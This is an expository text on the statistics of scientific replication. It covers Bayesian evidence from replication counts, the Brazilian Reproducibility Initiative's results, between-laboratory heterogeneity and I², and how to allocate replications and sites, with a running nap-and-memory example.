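"At least three successes in ten" includes eight, nine and ten successes, which are the usual outcomes when the effect is real and power is 80%. A reader normally knows the exact count. If it is three, the probability that the effect is real is less than 1%, rather than 90%, because replications of a real effect would hardly ever fail seven times in ten at that power. With only 20% power, the same three successes would give a probability of about 66%.

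For an exact record of s successes in k tries, Bayes' rule gives

odds afterwards = R × [(1 − β)/α]ˢ × [β/(1 − α)]ᵏ⁻ˢ.

With a 2.5% false-success rate and 80% power, each successful replication multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 32 (0.8/0.025), and each failure multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.2/0.975). If the odds start even, the probability that the effect is real falls to 17% after one failure, 4% after two and 0.9% after three. The table shows every possible record from three replications, again starting from even odds.

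| Successes in three repeats | Probability the effect is real, 80% power | Probability the effect is real, 30% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 27% |
| 1 | 57% | 86% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the row with one success, a majority vote records a failure even though the evidence can favour the finding. At 80% power, the evidence is close to balanced. At 30% power, it favours the finding by about six to one, because a false effect seldom produces even one success in three, while a real effect often produces two failures. When power is low, even three failures out of three leave the effect with a better than one in four chance of being real.

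These probabilities assume that a real effect has one known size, so that power is known too, and that the repeats are independent. Real projects may not meet these assumptions. If three laboratories use the same faulty stimulus, they are likely to fail together, and their three failures provide little more evidence than one. Moonesinghe and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations leave out selective reporting, which can quickly weaken the evidence from a run of successes. They consider meta-analysis a better summary in general, because a finding may have enough significant results to look secure even though its other studies point the opposite way and the combined effect is close to zero.

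### The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative applied several of these rules to the same data. It set out to replicate biomedical experiments published by Brazilian researchers, several times each. Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* that a single failed replication cannot refute a finding, because the failure can result from bias in the original study, an unnoticed difference in method, or chance. Repeating each experiment in three laboratories would show how much results vary when nobody has a stake in them, and whether the original result falls within that range.

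The organisers chose three common methods: the MTT assay, a colour test for living cells in a culture; RT-PCR, which measures how active a gene is; and the elevated plus maze, which tests anxiety in rats and mice. For each method they selected 20 experiments, 60 in total, from articles published between 1998 and 2017. Every experiment had shown a significant difference between two groups. They assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which made 180 planned replications.

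Each laboratory received the methods from the original article, without its results or authors' names, and filled in the missing steps as it saw fit. Amaral and colleagues avoided a standard protocol because they thought it would make the laboratories agree with one another more than independent research groups would, and so make the original result look like an outlier. Each replication had a large enough sample for 95% power to detect the original effect, measured in standard deviations.

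The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 replications, covering 56 experiments. For the rest, some laboratories could not obtain the materials, and others left the project or ran out of time. A committee that could not see the results then judged whether each replication was a valid test. It rejected 53, mostly because the laboratories had departed from the protocol, treated measurements as independent when they were not, or used samples that were too small. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments. Nine experiments had three, 27 had two and nine had one.

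The project had committed itself to five success criteria, with these results:

| Criterion | Experiments that met it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate inside the 95% prediction interval of the replications | 17 of 39 | 44% |
| At least half of the laboratories judged the result replicated | 19 of 45 | 42% |
| Pooled estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 | 29% |
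| At least half of the replications significant in the original direction | 10 of 45 | 22% |
| Pooled estimate significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 | 20% |

The bottom two criteria are the vote and the pooled test described earlier. They give almost the same rate as counting the replications individually, where 17 of 90 (19%) were significant. If most of the 45 effects had been real and equally strong everywhere, and the replications merely too small, pooling should have made many of them significant. Pooling two replications that each have 30% power gives a 53% chance of a significant result. The rates look more like what we would expect if some experiments replicated fairly reliably and most did not. Large differences between laboratories could also have kept pooling from helping, and one to three replications per experiment are too few to separate these explanations well.

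"At least half" also meant different things for different experiments. One success was enough for the 27 experiments with two valid replications and the nine with only one, while the nine with three needed two successes. If none of the 45 effects had existed, about 1.6 experiments would have been expected to pass by chance, nearly all of them from the group with two replications. Ten passed, so chance explains little of the 22% success rate. The organisers also checked the result when ties counted as failures.

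The top criterion is whether the original result could plausibly have come from one more laboratory like those in the project. It uses a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next laboratory's estimate should fall, which widens when replications are imprecise or disagree. Amaral and colleagues warned in their plan that this would make the criterion lenient. Many of the laboratory teams were also lenient, counting an effect in the same direction as the original as a success regardless of the statistical results.

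Low power reduced the rate for pooled significance and raised the rate for the prediction interval, much as it has opposite effects on the significance and equality tests of a single replication. Measurements varied much more in the replications than in the published experiments, especially with RT-PCR, so many replications had less power than planned. When the organisers kept only the 35 experiments whose combined replications had at least 80% power to detect the original relative difference, the rate for pooled significance rose from 20% to 26% and the rate for the prediction interval fell from 44% to 38%.

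The replications could be pooled in several ways. The organisers tried the Knapp–Hartung method, which bases the uncertainty of the pooled estimate on how much the replications differ, and found far fewer significant results. With two replications, this method requires an estimate to be 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant, rather than 1.96, because it is hard to estimate how much replications vary from only two results. Across all the combinations of criteria, subsets and analyses that the organisers ran, the replication rate ranged from 0% to 78%, with a median of 25%.

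### Why the better-replicated experiments do not show the effect of k

The project also calculated its rates for the 36 experiments with at least two valid replications and for the nine with three. By some criteria, these rates were higher than those for all 45 experiments, but the comparison does not support the conclusion that more replications per experiment raise the replication rate.

Every experiment was supposed to have three valid replications, but some ended up with fewer because a reagent never arrived, a laboratory dropped out or the committee rejected the work. The number of valid replications was therefore not randomly assigned. An experiment that three teams could complete properly is likely to be simpler or better described than one that only one team could. The project's data show signs of this. Departures from the protocol were more serious in the animal experiments and milder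 in those using the MTT assay, and MTT effects also shrank less between the original and the replications. A subset with more valid replications may therefore contain a higher proportion of experiments that would have replicated anyway.

The criteria also change with k. Going from two replications to three raises the number of successes needed from one to two, which makes the vote harder to pass. The third replication also gives the pooled test more power and usually narrows the prediction interval. A difference between the subsets therefore combines these mechanical effects with any difference in the experiments. With only nine experiments, each one moves the rate by 11 percentage points. If three of the nine had succeeded, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12% to 65%.

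A cleaner comparison would use the same experiments throughout. An analyst could take the nine experiments with three valid replications and work out the verdicts from each replication alone, from each pair, and from all three. Any change in the rate would then come from the number of replications and the rule for combining them, although nine experiments would be too few for a precise answer.

In *Reproducibility*, an eLife interview, the coordinating team says it would now plan five or six replications of each experiment, even if that meant testing fewer experiments, because some replications are bound to fall through. Half of the team's 180 planned replications produced valid results, and only nine of the 60 planned experiments (15%) ended up with three valid replications. If each planned replication had an independent 50% chance of being valid, planning six per experiment would leave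 about 66% of experiments with at least three valid replications.

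## Why ten laboratories differ from one large sample

Pooling many small replications is equivalent to one large one only if naps work equally well in every laboratory. But naps might help sleep-deprived students more than rested ones, or work better in a quiet building. Statisticians call this variation between laboratories heterogeneity and write its standard deviation as τ.

A laboratory can reduce its sampling error by recruiting more volunteers, but it still measures the effect of naps on its own volunteers in its own rooms. Only results from other laboratories can show how far that effect is from the average across laboratories.

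### Eight hundred volunteers, divided differently

Suppose that k laboratories each produce an estimate with sampling variance v. The average of their estimates has variance

τ²/k + v/k.

Splitting a fixed number of volunteers among more laboratories leaves v/k unchanged but reduces τ²/k. With a single laboratory, the variance cannot fall below τ², whatever the sample size.

Suppose naps add 1 word on average (0.2 standard deviations) and τ is half a word (0.1 standard deviations). If the true effects follow a normal distribution, naps add between 0 and 2 words in about 95% of laboratories. An organiser who wants to know whether naps help on average can recruit 800 volunteers, 400 to nap and 400 to stay awake.

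If one laboratory tests all the participants, the standard error is √(2/400), or 0.071, and the usual formula gives 81% power. That formula leaves out τ, the standard deviation of the true effect between laboratories. With τ included, estimates from different laboratories of this size have a standard deviation of √(0.005 + 0.01), or 0.122, and only 69% are significant and positive. If the average effect is zero and τ is still 0.1, a single laboratory reports a success 13% of the time instead of 2.5%.

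Averaging over ten laboratories with 40 people in each group gives the same total sampling variance as one large sample, but divides τ² by ten. If the organiser knows τ and allows for it, the ten laboratories have 73% power and a false-success rate of 2.5%. The single laboratory has 69% power, but its false-success rate is five times as high. With a threshold strict enough to lower that rate to 2.5%, its power would be 37%. The table shows other ways of dividing the 800 volunteers. Both power columns are for a false-success rate of 2.5%, and the last column uses the Knapp–Hartung method.

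| Laboratories | People per group in each | False successes if the organiser ignores τ | Power, τ known | Power, τ estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 12.9% | 37% | – |
| 2 | 200 | 8.3% | 52% | 13% |
| 5 | 80 | 4.9% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 40 | 3.7% | 73% | 63% |
| 40 | 10 | 2.8% | 79% | 77% |

The estimate from a single laboratory with unlimited volunteers would have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the combined estimate from two laboratories with 200 people per group. If the single laboratory ignored τ, recruiting more people would raise its false-success rate towards 50%. When the average effect is zero, half of all laboratories have a local effect above zero, and a large enough sample will detect almost any of these effects.

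McShane and Böckenholt (2014), in *You Cannot Step Into the Same River Twice*, warn that standard power formulas are too optimistic because they ignore this variation, so replications fail more often than their planners expect. This variation pulls power towards 50%, so the warning applies to replications planned with more than 50% power, as most are. When power is below 50%, the variation raises it. For example, if naps added only half a word on average, the laboratory with 400 people per group would have a nominal power of 29% but an actual power of 38%, because naps might work better than average there.

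Kenny and Judd (2019), in *The unappreciated heterogeneity of effect sizes*, conclude that the common preference for one large, definitive study is misguided. The table supports this conclusion for the average effect across laboratories. The advantage of many small laboratories would shrink if effects varied more among small studies than among large ones, a pattern that *Beyond Random Effects* reports from dozens of meta-analyses. Even so, the ten laboratories' average would become as uncertain as the single laboratory's estimate only if τ were 0.32 among small laboratories, more than three times its value among large ones.

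### Whether a local effect counts as a replication

Calling the 13% "false successes" assumes that the claim under test is about the average laboratory. In Hedges and Schauer's fixed-studies framework, researchers draw conclusions only about the studies they have. In the random-studies framework, they treat those studies as a sample from a larger population of possible studies. Suppose naps add half a word in one laboratory and nothing on average across laboratories. A success reported by that laboratory would be correct for its own volunteers but not for naps in general.

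*Heterogeneity Is Replicable* (Simmons and Simonsohn, 2019) argues that critics of single replications confuse replicability with generalisability. To establish a finding, the paper says, researchers must show that it recurs under some conditions they can specify. Whether it also holds under other conditions is a separate question. Kenny and Judd replied that every replication involves generalisation, because nobody can recreate the original situation and sample exactly.

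Kenny and Judd are right that a second team always works with different people in a different place. How much this matters depends on how large τ is among teams using the same materials. If τ is close to zero, the local effect and the average effect are nearly the same, and both framings lead to the same conclusion.

### Estimating the average and τ together

A fixed-effect analysis, the usual method of pooling, allows only for sampling error, so it describes the average effect in the laboratories that took part. A random-effects analysis treats those laboratories as a sample and weights each estimate by 1/(v + τ²) instead of 1/v, where v is the estimate's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects across laboratories. Adding τ² widens the confidence interval and makes the weights more equal. If τ is 0.1, a laboratory with 400 people per group gets ten times the weight of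 one with 40 in a fixed-effect analysis, but four times in a random-effects analysis.

The analyst rarely knows τ and has to estimate it from the same data. When all the laboratories are the same size, a simple method is to calculate the variance of their estimates and subtract the sampling variance. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero.

This method works badly with few laboratories. In the ten-laboratory example, the estimates should have a variance of 0.06, of which 0.05 is sampling error and 0.01 is heterogeneity. But a variance calculated from only ten estimates has a standard error of about 0.028, nearly three times the heterogeneity. The estimate of τ is zero 41% of the time, compared with 56% if there were no heterogeneity, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence about whether the effect varies.

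A random-effects analysis with an estimated τ of zero is identical to a fixed-effect analysis, and its confidence interval is too narrow if the effect varies between laboratories. The Knapp–Hartung method avoids this problem by requiring stronger evidence when there are few laboratories. With this method, two laboratories have almost no chance of confirming the effect, and ten have 63% power instead of 73% (last column of the table). McShane and colleagues recommend fitting one model to the individual data from all the laboratories and all the effects in a project, so that information about one effect helps estimate the variation in others.

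### What I² measures

Researchers often report heterogeneity as I², the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v).

By a common rule of thumb, an I² of 25% is small, 50% is medium and 75% is large. Because I² is a proportion, analysts can calculate it for any measure of effect size, but it depends on how large the studies are. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) note in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* that making every study nine times as large raises I² from 25% to 75%, even though the true effects vary as much as before.

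In the nap example, a τ of 0.1 gives an I² of 17% with 40 people per group and 67% with 400. Whether an effect meets a threshold based on τ²/v also depends on group size. According to Hedges and Schauer, high-energy physicists conventionally treat a ratio of up to 1/4 as negligible. The nap effect's ratio is 0.2 with 40 people per group, which is within that limit, and 2 with 400, which is far above it. A reader needs τ itself to judge how far a single replication might stray from the average.

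### How much effects vary under a shared protocol

The first Many Labs project gave 36 sites the same materials, which participants completed in a web browser. McShane and colleagues point out that all 14 effects the project confirmed had heterogeneity estimates above zero, with an average I² of 40%. They also cite an analysis of 1,000 of the project's participants who were recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and took part on seven different days. Treating each day as a separate laboratory gave nonzero heterogeneity estimates for nine of the 14 effects and an average I² of 21%.

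McShane and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound. The organisers had tried to remove every difference in method, so the remaining variation came almost entirely from differences between the participants. Ordinary meta-analyses in psychology, which combine studies with different designs and measures, have a median I² of more than 70%. McShane and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity is unavoidable in psychology, and they want future projects to vary their methods deliberately to find out which details matter.

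Simmons and Simonsohn dispute the evidence from Mechanical Turk. Because I² cannot be negative, chance alone makes it positive on average. With seven groups and ideal data, its expected value is about 12% even without heterogeneity. The Many Labs data also violate some assumptions behind I², which raises it further. When Simmons and Simonsohn reshuffled the data to remove real differences between days, they got an average I² of 24%, slightly more than the 21% in the actual data. The variation between days is therefore not evidence of heterogeneity.

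In a test of their own, they showed people a rounded shape and a jagged one and asked which of two Dutch names, one a girl's and one a boy's, suited the rounded shape better. They used 50 pairs of names and collected about 100 answers for each. The preference for the girl's name varied greatly from pair to pair, with an I² of 78%. Almost two years later, Simmons and Simonsohn repeated the study for all 50 pairs. The effects from the two rounds correlated at 0.77, close to the 0.79 expected if sampling error were the only source of change. So effects can differ greatly between designs and still be stable when researchers repeat the same design. However, both rounds used the same online platform, so the experiment shows little about differences between laboratories.

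Olsson-Collentine and colleagues collected 68 meta-analyses from 13 multi-laboratory projects in which every laboratory used the same materials. Heterogeneity was not significant in 48 of them (71%). I² was closer to zero than to 25% in 31 of the meta-analyses and closest to 75% in 12. For effects measured in standard deviations, the median estimate of τ was 0.09, with a quarter of the estimates practically zero and a quarter above 0.16.

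Some heterogeneity was still present. Of the tests, 29% were significant, and 76% of the estimates were above zero. If none of the effects varied, about 5% of the tests would be significant by chance, and fewer than half of the estimates would be above zero. The variation was concentrated in certain effects. Some of the highest values came from studies of anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen influences their estimates. One anchoring question asked about the population of Chicago, which people living nearby are more likely to know. The Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, showed no measurable variation across 21 sites.

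Larger effects tended to vary more. Among 43 effects measured as differences between means, the correlation between the size of the average effect and τ was 0.77. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues suggest that differences in measurement quality may partly explain this. Imprecise measurement shrinks an effect proportionally. If three laboratories' measurements shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to 60%, 70% and 80% of its size, they will find correlations of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, whereas a true correlation of zero would stay at zero in all three.

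Effects that were close to zero on average hardly varied between laboratories. In the 22 cases where the average did not differ significantly from zero, the mean estimate of τ was 0.018. Kenny and Judd agree that the evidence for heterogeneity is weak for such effects but say it is considerably stronger for real ones.

The 13% false-success rate for a single large replication assumed that the effect of naps averaged zero but still had a τ of 0.1. With τ at 0.018, the rate is 2.9%, barely above the nominal 2.5%. When a real effect varies, power still falls from 81% to 69%. For direct replications in psychology, relying on one site therefore probably causes more false failures than false successes.

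These results are limited because the projects mostly tested short tasks from social and cognitive psychology on students, and the 68 effects are not a random sample. The laboratories also shared their materials, so the variation measured between them is a lower bound, as McShane and colleagues argued. Teams that rebuild an experiment from a published description will introduce further differences. If these raised τ to 0.2 for an effect that was zero on average, one laboratory with 400 people per group would report a success 26% of the time.

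Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019) are much more pessimistic. They note that 39% of the 28 experiments in *Many Labs 2*, a later multi-laboratory project, had significant heterogeneity, even though tests for heterogeneity have low power. They calculate that if the difference between the true effects in an original study and its replication has a standard deviation of 0.49, the two effects will be within 0.1 of each other only 16% of the time. This standard deviation corresponds to a τ of 0.35, about four times the median that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found. With a τ of 0.09, the effects would be that close 57% of the time.

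### How many sites a test of heterogeneity needs

The standard test for heterogeneity extends the Q statistic to any number of studies. Each estimate's squared distance from the weighted average is divided by that estimate's variance, and Q is the sum of these ratios. If the true effects are all equal, Q should be about k − 1, where k is the number of studies. The test finds heterogeneity when Q is larger than chance would explain.

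Olsson-Collentine and colleagues simulated this test for each of their 68 meta-analyses. On average, it had 90% power when I² was 50%, but only 43% when I² was 25%. A typical project in their collection, with 22 laboratories of about 96 participants each, has about a 19% chance of detecting a τ of 0.1. So even when the test is nonsignificant, the effect may vary enough between laboratories to noticeably reduce the power of a single replication.

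The next table shows how many laboratories it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting a τ of 0.1.

| People per group in each laboratory | Laboratories needed | Total participants |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 370 | about 29,000 |
| 100 | about 75 | about 15,000 |
| 400 | 11 | 8,800 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

Measuring how much an effect varies between laboratories calls for a different design from measuring its average. Spreading participants over as many laboratories as possible is best for estimating the average, but to detect variation, each laboratory needs enough participants to measure its own effect fairly precisely. In *The design of replication studies* (2021), Hedges and Schauer argue that organisers should plan for sufficiently sensitive analyses as well as deciding which parts of an experiment must stay the same. An organiser who wants to know both whether naps help and how much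 the benefit varies would do better with a dozen large laboratories than with 100 small ones.

### Verdicts that allow for varying effects

A significant average does not show how often an effect occurs. For projects in which the effect varies, the biostatisticians Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele have proposed measures including the proportion of true effects that exceed a threshold the researchers consider meaningful. If naps add 0.2 standard deviations on average and τ is 0.1, the effect is above zero in 98% of laboratories, above 0.1 in 84% and above 0.3 in 16%. Someone deciding whether to recommend naps may find these figures more useful than knowing only that naps help on average.

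Their other main measure, P_orig, addresses whether the original study fits with the replications. It is the probability of an original estimate at least as far from the replications' average as the published one, assuming that the original study's true effect came from the same distribution as theirs. The difference between the two estimates is divided by

√(τ² + SE²original + SE²average).

The original nap study found an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.2. Suppose ten laboratories find an average of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.077 and a τ of 0.1. The difference of 0.3 is then 1.27 standard errors, which gives a P_orig of about 20%. The original result is compatible with the replications, even though it is two and a half times their average. Ignoring heterogeneity makes a conflict between an original study and its replications look more serious than it is.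 In this example, it would lower P_orig to 16%.

A project with only one replication of each finding cannot estimate τ, but it can use a value from other research. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) recalculated P_orig and two related measures using a τ of 0.21, taken from a review of multi-laboratory replications. The results hardly changed, probably because the original experiments and the replications had such large standard errors that heterogeneity added little to the total uncertainty.

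## From verdicts to a project's replication rate

If π is the share of a project's findings whose effects are real, the project's expected replication rate is

π × power + (1 − π) × false-success rate.

Suppose a project tests 100 findings once each, 60 of the effects are real, and each replication has 80% power. On average, 48 of the real effects and one of the 40 nonexistent effects will pass, so the expected replication rate is 49%. The count of failures does not distinguish the 12 real effects that fail from the 39 nonexistent ones.

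Power here is the average across the real effects. The share π describes only the findings chosen for replication, which are nearly all significant published results. Vu (2022) shows in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Selective Publication?* that the rate therefore does not depend on how many non-significant results journals print. In Vu's example, where every true effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero and replicators aim for 90% power, the rate is 77% whether journals print everything, print only significant results, or favour non-significant ones five to one.

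The false-success rate depends on the success criterion. In the simulation by Muradchanian and colleagues, combining each replication with its original counted far more spurious effects as successes than the plain significance test did. If half the findings were real and journals published only significant originals, then at those error rates the same project would have a replication rate of 52% by the significance test and 70% by the combined estimate.

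### Working backwards from 36%

Rearranging the formula gives the share of real effects that an observed rate implies:

π = (observed rate − false-success rate) / (power − false-success rate).

The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project reported a replication rate of 36%. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (Ingre and Nilsonne, 2018) gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 46% for that rate. The table applies the formula with a false-success rate of 2.5%.

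| Average power assumed | Share real if the rate is 36% | If it is 27% | If it is 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 37% | 27% | 49% |
| 75% | 46% | 34% | 60% |
| 50% | 71% | 52% | 92% |
| 36% | 100% | 73% | Impossible |

If the replications had 92% power, most of the findings were false. If they had 50% power, most were real, and if they had 36%, all were. Testing more findings would narrow the confidence interval, but the project would still need to know its power to tell which row applies.

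The replicators intended their average power to be 92%, but they calculated it from the original estimates, which are usually too large. Original estimates can also have the wrong sign, in which case a replication has less than a 2.5% chance of "success" because it would have to repeat the mistake. Using only the original studies, Vu predicted what each of three projects would find if the only problem were how replicators set their sample sizes. Vu predicted 60% for experimental economics, where the observed rate was 61%, and 55% for social science experiments, where it was 57%. The prediction for psychology was also 55%, but the observed rate was 35% in the data Vu used. Sample sizes therefore explain about two-thirds of psychology's shortfall from 92%, and false findings, differences between studies and other causes could explain the rest.

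Ingre and Nilsonne added a second equation to make up for the missing information. It relates the share of significant original findings that are real to the original studies' power and the proportion of tested hypotheses that were true. Because the replications were slightly larger than the originals, Ingre and Nilsonne assumed that they had 6 to 10 percentage points more power. The only number left to guess was the proportion of true hypotheses. If it was 10%, the original studies had 59% power, the replications had 67%, and 52% of the published findings were real. If it was between 5% and 20%, between 42% and 62% of the findings were real. This range is narrower than the table's, but it depends on an assumption about how many of the psychologists' hypotheses were true, which cannot be checked using the replications.

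### Dividing 120 replications

An organiser can instead raise power by replicating each finding more than once, but can then test fewer findings. Suppose the budget covers 120 replications of equal size, each with 50% power, and half of all findings in the field are real. Suppose also that the organiser pools the replications of each finding and that real effects do not vary between laboratories.

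| Design | Power per finding | Expected rate | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 findings once | 50% | 26% | −24 points | 4 points | 24 points |
| 40 findings three times | 92% | 47% | −3 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| 12 findings ten times | over 99.9% | 51% | +1 point | 14 points | 14 points |

The bias is the expected rate minus 50%, the true share of real findings. The standard error is √(r(1 − r)/m), where r is the expected rate and m is the number of findings. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

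Testing 120 findings once each gives the most precise rate, but that rate is too low, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 18% to 34%. Testing 12 findings ten times each gives nearly the right rate on average, but any one project could easily report 30% or 70%. Testing each finding three times gives the smallest combined error of the three designs.

Most of the imprecision with 12 findings comes from the choice of findings, because a random sample of 12 may include four real effects or eight. If the organiser wants to know only about the chosen findings, and exactly half of them are real, the standard error is about 3 points in all three designs. Schauer and colleagues note that projects seldom choose findings at random, so claims about a whole field are often hard to justify.

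An organiser who knows the power can remove the bias with the inversion formula. The corrected estimates average 50% in every design, with standard errors of 8.5 points for 120 findings, 8.8 for 40 and 14.8 for 12. With this correction, single replications do slightly better than three repeats, but that advantage disappears if the organiser misjudges the power. The next table shows the average corrected estimate when the true power of each replication is 50%.

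| Power the organiser assumes for one replication | 120 findings once | 40 findings three times | 12 findings ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 31% | 46% | 50% |

With ten repeats, a real effect is almost certain to pass under any of these assumptions, so little needs correcting, but with one repeat the answer depends mainly on which assumption is used.

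These figures make repeats look more effective because they are calculated with the same power for every real effect. Ingre and Nilsonne cite evidence from biomedical meta-analyses that power is often either very low or very high. If half of the real effects have 95% power and the other half 5%, the average is still 50%, so single replications still give a rate of 26%. But three repeats raise it only to 28%, and ten to 30%. Single replications already detect nearly all of the high-power effects, and ten repeats of an effect with 5% power still have only a 17% chance of detecting it.

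The comparison also assumes that the first replication of a finding costs no more than later ones. In practice, a team has to obtain materials and rebuild the experiment before the first replication. If that preparation costs as much as two replications, the same budget covers 40 findings with one replication each, 24 with three each or 10 with ten each. Even if power is known, the corrected estimate then has a standard error of 15 points with one replication per finding, compared with 11 with three.

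A project can also increase power by running a single, larger replication of each finding. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, recommend 90% power to detect an effect half to two-thirds the size of the original. For an original result close to p = 0.05, they calculate that this takes roughly ten times the original sample at half the effect size, or six times at two-thirds. A project that followed this advice for weak original results would therefore use about as many participants per finding as one that ran six to ten replications of the original size, and could test correspondingly few findings.

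### The smallest effect worth counting

Raising power also creates a problem because, as Vu and Faridani point out, the power to detect any effect other than exactly zero approaches 100% as the sample grows. They estimate that the sample sizes in three large projects raised the expected replication rates by 30% to 36% compared with replications of the original size. If hardly any effects are exactly zero, a project with unlimited participants would confirm nearly every finding whose original estimate had the right sign.

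Suppose naps help people remember a quarter of a word more on average, a difference nobody would notice. The table shows how often replications of different sizes would find a statistically significant benefit.

| Volunteers | Quarter-word effect, tested against zero | Quarter-word effect, tested against half a word | Two-word effect, tested against half a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 1% | 32% |
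| 1,000 | 12% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 71% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The last two columns use a smallest effect of interest of half a word, meaning that the organiser would not care whether a smaller effect exists. A finding counts as replicated only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above half a word, rather than above zero. More volunteers then help to separate useful effects from trivial ones, instead of making trivial effects count as successes. However, the stricter test reduces the power of small replications. With 100 volunteers, the power to detect a two-word effect falls from 52% to 32%.

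*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* criticises the habit of sorting scientific claims into true and false, and argues that low replication rates do not imply that most of science is wrong. Ingre and Nilsonne accept that their method relies on such a division but argue that researchers can draw the line somewhere other than zero. If the line is half a word on a memory test, π in the rate formula becomes the share of effects larger than that, and the false-success rate is at most 2.5%. But a project with 100 findings needs 100 such lines, set before the data arrive, and half a word has no obvious equivalent in a study of voting or prejudice.

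Some replicators instead judge success by how close the new estimate is to the original. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (Pawel, Consonni and Held, 2023) describes one version, in which a replication succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects lies entirely within a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the nap finding could never pass. The original estimate's standard error alone is 0.2, so even with unlimited new volunteers, the interval would extend at least 0.33 on either side of the estimated difference.

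### Summaries that do not count verdicts

Projects also report statistics that avoid yes-or-no verdicts. Schauer and colleagues examined several of these and found that most can mislead, even when a project covers many findings.

Another measure of reproducibility is the average ratio of the replication effect to the original effect. Holzmeister and colleagues prefer it to the replication rate because the replications' power does not directly affect it. They also show how the two are related. If half of the findings replicate and those effects average 80% of their original size, the mean ratio is about 40%.

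Schauer and colleagues object that dividing a replication's noisy estimate by the original's gives erratic results. If both studies have 80 participants and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the true ratio is 1, but the estimated ratio has a 33% chance of falling below 0.1 and an 18% chance of exceeding 2. Averaging many ratios may not help, because an original estimate close to zero can produce a ratio large enough to dominate the average. In simulations using the standard errors from three real projects, the average fell below 0.1 about a third of the time when every effect was 0.2. It became reliable only when the effects were large, around 0.8.

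Those simulations did not require the original results to be significant. Most real projects replicate significant findings, whose estimates cannot be close to zero, so the most extreme ratios should be rarer in practice. But selecting significant originals also lowers the average ratio. If naps add two words in both studies, each with 100 volunteers, and only significant originals are replicated, the average ratio is about 0.75. The ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of how inflated published estimates are, but it does not show that the effects themselves have shrunk.

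Another common statistic is the correlation between original and replication effects across findings, which sampling error weakens. If the variance of the true effects across findings equals the sampling variance of each estimate, the expected correlation is only about 0.5, even when every replication has the same true effect as its original. Unlimited repeats of each replication would raise it to about 0.71, because they would remove sampling error from the replication effects but not from the original ones. Schauer and colleagues calculate that if every finding had replicated perfectly, the expected correlations in the three projects would still be below 0.8, and possibly below 0.6. A high correlation doesn't establish that the effects agree in size, since it would be perfect if every original effect were 100 times as large as its replication effect.

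A project can also count how many replication estimates fall within the 95% prediction interval of their originals. If the true effects in every pair are the same, 95% should. With 80 participants per study, 76% still would if the true effects in every pair differed by 0.4 standard deviations. An analysis of the 2015 psychology project found 77%, about what differences that large would produce.

Average differences are less noisy. Schauer and colleagues estimate that the psychology project had 80% power to detect an average difference of only 0.05 standard deviations between originals and replications. However, differences can cancel out. If half of the replications find much larger effects than the originals and half find much smaller ones, the average difference can be zero even though every effect changed in size.

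Some projects test whether significant results are as common among the replications as among the originals. This test compares the power of the two sets of studies, so it can find a difference even when the effects are the same in both. If the originals have 40% power and the replications 60%, the test wrongly indicates a replication problem 27% of the time with 25 findings and 80% of the time with 100.

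The psychology project also used a version of Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the failed replications to test whether any of them missed a real effect, but can't show which ones did. With 50 failures, the test works well only if about 12 of them missed real effects despite having 80% power. The chance that 12 such replications would all fail is less than one in 100 million. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the failures were correct.

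### How many sites, and how large

Pawel and colleagues offer a way to choose a replication's sample size in advance. Like Micheloud and Held, they average over the true effects plausible given the original data, but they also allow for variation between laboratories. Replicators who suspect the original estimate is exaggerated can shift the plausible effects towards zero. The method then finds the smallest sample that gives, say, an 80% chance of meeting the chosen success criterion.

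Applying this method to every finding in a project moves participants from findings with strong original evidence to those with weak evidence. For one original result with p below 0.0001, Pawel and colleagues found that a replication with a third of the original sample size would be enough under every criterion they considered except the one that requires the original and replication effects to be nearly equal. The project could assign the participants it saves to less convincing findings without increasing its total sample.

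For several sites, they assume that each participant has the same cost, that each site adds a fixed cost, and that all sites recruit equally. With m sites and n participants per site, the total cost is

m × (cost per participant × n + cost per site).

They look for the design that estimates the average effect most precisely for a given cost. For effects measured in standard deviations, the best number of participants per site is

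(2/τ) × √(cost per site / cost per participant),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across sites. If effects vary more, the organiser should use more, smaller sites. If opening a site is expensive, fewer and larger ones are better. With τ at 0.05, the formula gives about 220 people per site if a site costs as much as 30 participants, and about 690 if it costs as much as 300.

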